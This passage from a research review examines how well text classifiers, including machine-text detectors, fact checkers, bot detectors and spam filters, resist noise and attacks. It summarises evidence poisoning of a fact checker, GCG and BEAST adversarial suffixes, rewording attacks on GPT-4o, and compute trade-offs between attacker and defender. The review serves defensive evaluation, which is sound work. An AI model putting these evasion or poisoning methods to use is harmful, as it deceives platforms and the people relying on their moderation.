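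These percentages are also imprecise because the test set contains only about 109 human texts. A 1% false alarm rate means wrongly flagging about one of them, so a single unusual text can move the threshold a long way. AUC avoids this problem because it compares all the machine texts with all the human ones. Measured by AUC, paraphrase was the hardest of these changes, at 0.935, compared with 0.967 for look-alikes and 0.982 for keyboard typos.

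PIFE runs each text through a cleaning program, measures how much the cleaning changed it, and gives the classifier those measurements along with the text. This makes sense for typos and odd characters, which cleaning removes, but a fluent paraphrase contains nothing to clean, so it is unclear why PIFE catches so many more of them. One possible reason is that the training data for the first method contained altered machine texts but no altered human ones. If PIFE used the same data, it could have learned that any sign of alteration means a machine wrote the text, and it might then flag human writing that has typos or was heavily edited. Teja and colleagues have not tested PIFE against attackers who try to keep its measurements low.

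The result also gives little information about how well the detector would work on text from other language models, because the same 13 models generated the training and test texts. Teja and colleagues expect such detectors to do worse on text from models not used in training.

### Evidence from outside the text

If a system can't tell from the wording whether a text is deceptive, it needs other evidence. Retrieved sources are the most direct kind, since they bear on whether a claim is true. However, they don't remove the problem of deception, because a deceiver can write sources too.

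Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked a BERT-based fact checker by adding misleading sentences to the Wikipedia collection it uses as evidence. For each false claim, a program rewrote relevant sentences to support the claim and added up to two of them beside the originals. The checker's accuracy on false claims fell from 71.2% to 38.4%, or to 44% with only one added sentence, even though the true evidence was still there. A separate attack replaced evidence with fluent paraphrases that left out the relevant detail. This lowered accuracy on true claims from 89.0% to 51.0% without adding anything false.

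These figures are from 2022, and later systems may weigh conflicting sources better. Wei and colleagues matched published attacks with published defences and found no defence aimed directly at attacks that manipulate the search step, or at planted documents that work for many questions.

Query limits protect well against attacks that search word by word, as the fall from 90% to zero on partisan articles suggests, but much less against rewriting. Bethany and colleagues' attack achieved most of its success within four queries, so even halving its limit from ten to five would still allow most of its successes. A limit per account also does little against someone who has many accounts or can train a substitute classifier to practise on. Hiding the numerical score also helps, because both BERT-Attack and TREPAT depend on it.

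In the BODEGA study, Przybyła and colleagues recommend **human review**. They suggest using classifiers to choose what people check first, not what a platform removes, but they did not measure how well this works. Reviewers can often spot clumsy word substitutions, which made readers in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspect that a computer was involved. Fluent rewrites lack that clue, and a reviewer who sees only the sentence about the bridge has no more information than the classifier. Review therefore helps most when people have time to look things up. Automated help can also do harm. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which fact checks written by a language model sometimes made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

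**Account history** can provide evidence of intent that a single sentence can't. One wrong post about a bridge looks like a mistake, but forty wrong posts from a week-old account don't. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) measured how much such information helps to detect automated accounts, using data from 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One classifier used 12 simple text features, such as the number of links and hashtags in a post. Another used 24 account features, such as the account's age and its numbers of followers and posts.

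On unaltered test data, the text classifier had an AUC of 0.842 and the account classifier 0.981. Katyal then rewrote the bots' posts to match people's use of links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. The text classifier's AUC fell to 0.785, while the account classifier's stayed at 0.981 because none of its features depend on what a post says. The drop probably understates the danger, because fixed rules did the rewriting and a language model would also change the vocabulary and phrasing. On the other hand, the text classifier was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with 12 features, and a fine-tuned encoder would have had more information to use.

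The AUC of 0.981 probably overstates how well account history can separate bots from humans today. In this dataset, 46% of the human accounts and 1% of the bots had a verified badge, which Twitter then gave mainly to public figures. The typical human account had about 9,800 followers, and the typical bot had about 175. It is much easier to tell a bot from a well-known person than from an ordinary new user. Removing the badge and the other profile features lowered the AUC only to 0.980, but the difference in followers remained.

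The data dates from 2017 and 2018, before Twitter sold verification, and operators can now buy old accounts with a believable history. Katyal suggests watching for sudden changes in an account's behaviour, though the study didn't test this. Account history also can't replace a judgment about the text, because some bots post accurate weather reports and people with old, well-filled accounts spread false claims.

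## Are larger models more robust than fine-tuned encoders?

A developer whose encoder fails under noise or attack could try fine-tuning a larger classifier or switching to a generative model, which may have a hundred times as many parameters and can classify from a written instruction. These two options need separate tests because a generative model differs from an encoder in more than size.

### Bigger classifiers under attack

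*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of how model size affects robustness. The researchers used generative models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a classification layer and fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples per task, so the resulting classifiers do the same job as a fine-tuned encoder. Pythia suits this test because its ten models differ in size but were trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

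Each of the six tasks had two possible answers. Two were standard tasks, detecting spam and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Two others were choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations and choosing the more harmless. The last two, which used examples generated by a program, were checking whether two passwords matched and deciding which of two words was longer.

All three attacks add a short string to the text, normally at the end. The simplest tries up to 1,280 random ten-token strings. GCG, a white-box attack, uses gradients to improve ten tokens step by step. BEAST, a black-box attack, builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven most damaging versions at each step. One attacked email is an automatic scheduling message followed by "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" and more unrelated words. The additions look strange, but they don't change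 the correct label.

On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size did not affect robustness, although clean accuracy rose from about 88% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness.

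Howe and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5 chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, and each increase in size made the models more robust. The researchers attribute this to the chatbots' safety training, which suggests that size helps more when a model has also been trained for robustness.

### How much the attacker spends

The film-review figures come from only ten steps of GCG, and more steps would raise them. Howe and colleagues describe the relation between an attack's success rate $\rho$ and its computation $\kappa$ with

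$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b \kappa^a,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, the task and the attack. They measure $\kappa$ as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model, so that models of different sizes are comparable.

An attack that succeeds 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. If $a$ is 1, ten times the computation raises the odds to 2.5 and the success rate to 71%. If $a$ is 0.5, the success rate rises only to 44%. Under GCG, larger Pythia models generally had a smaller $a$ on spam and film reviews, so extra computation helped the attacker less. Size hardly mattered on the password and word-length tasks. Under BEAST, larger models had a larger $a$ on spam.

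### The race between attack and defence

Howe and colleagues then applied adversarial training, using real attacked texts instead of shifted vectors. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts, targeting the current version of the model, and then trained it on 1,000 examples, some clean and some attacked. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each round required more.

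To compare the two sides, the researchers plotted computation spent on adversarial training along the horizontal axis and the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate along the vertical one. Both axes are logarithmic. Each model size gives a roughly straight line, which means that

$$\text{attack cost} \propto (\text{defence cost})^s,$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, doubling the adversarial training would double the attacker's cost. All the measured slopes on the spam task were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training raises the attacker's cost by only 41%, and the defender has to spend four times as much to double it. If both sides double their spending, the attack succeeds more often than before.

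But each line describes a single model as it trains for longer, and a defender can also switch to a larger model. A larger model increases the compute needed for every pass through the network by the same factor for both sides, which alone would move the line diagonally, up and to the right. Howe and colleagues found that the lines for larger models moved up and to the left, so the attacker needed more compute for a given amount of training. If this trend continues, a defender who increases both model size and training could eventually make attacks require more compute than the defence.

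That prediction extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters. The plot also compares the compute used to train the defender's model once with the compute used to attack a single text. Someone who needs a separate string for each of a million spam messages would need a million times as much attack compute. However, the slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

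How much protection models lose against a new attack depends on how it differs from the one used in training. Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, which likewise puts its string at the end of the text. When GCG instead inserted its string 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When the string came at the start, training did not reliably protect models of any size. The models may have partly learned to discount odd text near the end, much as the question-answering model retrained on distractors had learned to ignore the last sentence.

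### What carries over to encoders

Size alone doesn't guarantee robustness, and this is the finding that carries over best. Results for encoders also support it. The table shows the scores of four undefended encoders on SST-2 film-review sentences in Wang and Lin's benchmark. BGE-M3 is a recent encoder built to produce text embeddings.

| Encoder | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under TextBugger |
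|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109 million | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% |
| RoBERTa | 124 million | 93.79% | 7.80% | 31.52% |
| DeBERTa | 184 million | 95.22% | 8.57% | 39.65% |
| BGE-M3 | 567 million | 93.36% | 6.59% | 38.00% |

BGE-M3 has five times as many parameters as BERT but the same accuracy under TextFooler. It is more accurate than BERT under TextBugger, but so is DeBERTa, which is a third of BGE-M3's size. The four encoders also differ in design and pretraining data, so the table doesn't show the effect of size alone.

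The slopes and success rates from the Pythia experiments probably don't carry over to fine-tuned encoders. Those experiments added a string of nonsense to the end of an email, which is a different threat from replacing a word in the middle with a synonym. The added string may also do more damage to models that process text from left to right, because classifiers built on them usually base their answer on the last token's vector, which can draw on everything before it. BERT classifiers use the start marker's vector instead. Most encoder families also come in only two or three sizes, too few to fit a trend.

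There is less evidence on random noise, but it doesn't favour larger models either. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 classifiers on clean text, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Both scored 71% on film reviews with 20% character noise.

### Encoders and generative models on noisy text

*Beyond Clean Text* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) compared larger models with fine-tuned encoders on Bangla news. The task was event detection, which means finding the word that signals an event, such as "injured", and choosing one of 40 event types. Because the models label individual words instead of the whole text, the results are only an indirect guide to text classification.

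The researchers fine-tuned all the encoders' parameters but fine-tuned the generative models with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The generative models received the definition of one event type at a time, so they processed each sentence 40 times. One noisy test used automatic transcripts of television news, and the other used the clean test sentences with simulated typos in 10% to 40% of words.

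The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. The average under noise weights transcripts and typos equally. The last column shows that average for models also trained on transcripts.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | Transcripts | Typos | Average under noise | The same, after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT Large, encoder | 335 million | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 60.9 |
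| XLM-R Large, encoder | 550 million | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3, generative | 4 billion | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1, generative | 8 billion | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 54.9 | 64.0 |

Sijan and colleagues conclude that the generative models are markedly more robust, because Llama lost only 2.7 points under noise while BanglaBERT lost 14.6. But Llama scored 11 points lower than BanglaBERT without noise, and the two scored about the same with it. XLM-R lost 11.4 points, far more than either generative model, but still had the highest average under noise, so it is the better choice for noisy text.

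Llama's small loss also depended on its prompt. When the prompt omitted the definitions of the event types, Llama lost 6.9 points and averaged 48.4 under noise. But the scoring may understate the generative models' performance, because it rejects an answer that names the right event but adds or omits a word ending.

The choice of encoder mattered as much as the choice between an encoder and a generative model. The smaller versions of BanglaBERT and XLM-R both scored 67.35 on clean text, but scored 51.4 and 58.5 respectively on text with typos.

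The apparent effect of size also depends on the measure. The large encoders lost about a point more under noise than the small ones, which Sijan and colleagues take as a sign that scaling does little for encoder robustness. But the encoders' averages under noise rose with size, from 57.0 to 59.2 for XLM-R and from 54.1 to 54.3 for BanglaBERT. Size helped the generative models on both measures. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost 2.7 points and averaged 54.9 under noise, while the one with 1 billion lost 6.4 points and averaged 48.2.

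The generative models' advantage was clearest when a typo fell on the event word. With typos in 40% of words, the larger generative models found misspelled event words significantly more often than the encoders did. When the typos affected only the surrounding words, most differences were no longer significant, and XLM-R often beat the smaller generative models. Sentiment and topic classifiers can usually use several words, so this advantage may matter less for them.

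Adding transcripts to the training data cut BanglaBERT's loss under noise from 14.6 to 7.9 points. Sijan and colleagues therefore describe noisy training as especially useful for encoders. But Llama's average score under noise rose more, by 9.1 points compared with 6.6 for each of the two large encoders. Llama's score on clean text also rose, by 7.4 points, so part of its gain probably came from having almost twice as much training data.

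The encoders improved almost entirely on the kind of noise they had trained on. BanglaBERT's score rose from 58.3 to 69.4 on transcripts but only from 50.3 to 52.4 on typos. After this training, it did about as well on transcripts as on clean news, which suggests that the transcripts had lost little information and that it had scored lower before mainly because they were unfamiliar.

### Encoders and generative models under attack

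Przybyła and colleagues compared fine-tuned BERT with two fine-tuned versions of Gemma, from an earlier generation than the Gemma model in the Bangla study. The table gives the BODEGA score for the best of eight attacks at making unreliable texts pass as credible. This score is higher when an attack succeeds more often and changes the text less, so a lower score means a more robust classifier.

| Task | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
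|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Partisan news | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

According to the paper's summary, attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. This is a relative difference from fact checking, where attacks scored 0.41 on BERT and 0.52 on Gemma, an absolute difference of 0.11 on BODEGA's scale from 0 to 1. On partisan news, the larger Gemma was much more robust than BERT, with a score 0.26 lower.

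When any change of answer counted as a successful attack, BERT and the larger Gemma were each more robust on two tasks. BERT had the lower, more robust score on fact checking (0.53 to Gemma's 0.58) and marginally on rumours (0.20 to 0.21). Gemma was more robust on propaganda (0.44 to BERT's 0.50) and partisan news (0.45 to 0.60).

Przybyła and colleagues suggest that smaller models may suit such tasks better. The figures support only the weaker claim that a model with many times BERT's parameters is not reliably harder to fool. Gemma had a slightly higher F1 than BERT on unaltered fact-checking texts (0.97 compared with 0.94), but this did not make it more resistant to attack. As in the Bangla study, the researchers fine-tuned only a small part of the generative models, which may have affected the comparison.

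### Models that classify from an instruction

The generative models in both studies had been trained on the task. Models that are only given an instruction could behave differently, since they haven't learned shortcuts from a particular training set. Wang and Lin left these models out of their attacks because the ones they tried were less accurate even before any attack. Llama 3 8B scored 89.5% on SST-2 without examples in its prompt, compared with 91.5% for BERT and 95.2% for DeBERTa. Lower accuracy is no longer a reason to leave out the best models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched BERT on short film-review phrases when its prompt included examples.

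Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both instructed to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An older attack based on typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases succeeded about 0% to 1% of the time. When a language model instead adapted its rewording to the classifier's answers, 25% to 97% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack.

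A low success rate under an old attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. In the attacks on fact-checking pipelines, too, word swaps mostly failed and rewriting often succeeded. But the 25% to 97% success rates may be too high, because a language model judged whether each new text kept the original meaning. A hateful comment that becomes mild enough to pass the filter may no longer be hateful. Sultana and colleagues also didn't run the same attacks on an encoder fine-tuned for the same tasks, so their results don't show which kind of classifier is more robust.

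GPT-4o is also well behind current models. The most recent evidence is from a different kind of test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which measures how consistently models answer easy questions. Its 544 questions, some with images, come in groups of four close variants. For example, one question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models current in May and June 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries.

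The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and the variants in a group, these five averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five could answer every group correctly at least once, so they were able to solve the questions but did not do so reliably.

Part of the drop to 85.8% would occur even without a change in wording, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent answers all right only 88.5% of the time. The combined score therefore doesn't show how many errors the change in wording caused. Consistency on text alone is probably better than 85.8%, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Additional reasoning also helped much more on text and symbols than on images.

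This average does not show how much the models differ. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of groups answered consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, although each model answered at least 98.5% of the groups correctly at least once. The 12 include faster models as well as the most capable ones. Someone classifying millions of texts is more likely to choose a fast, cheap model, so results for the best models may not apply.

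The exam includes no deliberate attacks or fine-tuned encoders, but this kind of inconsistency would help anyone who can reword a message and try again.
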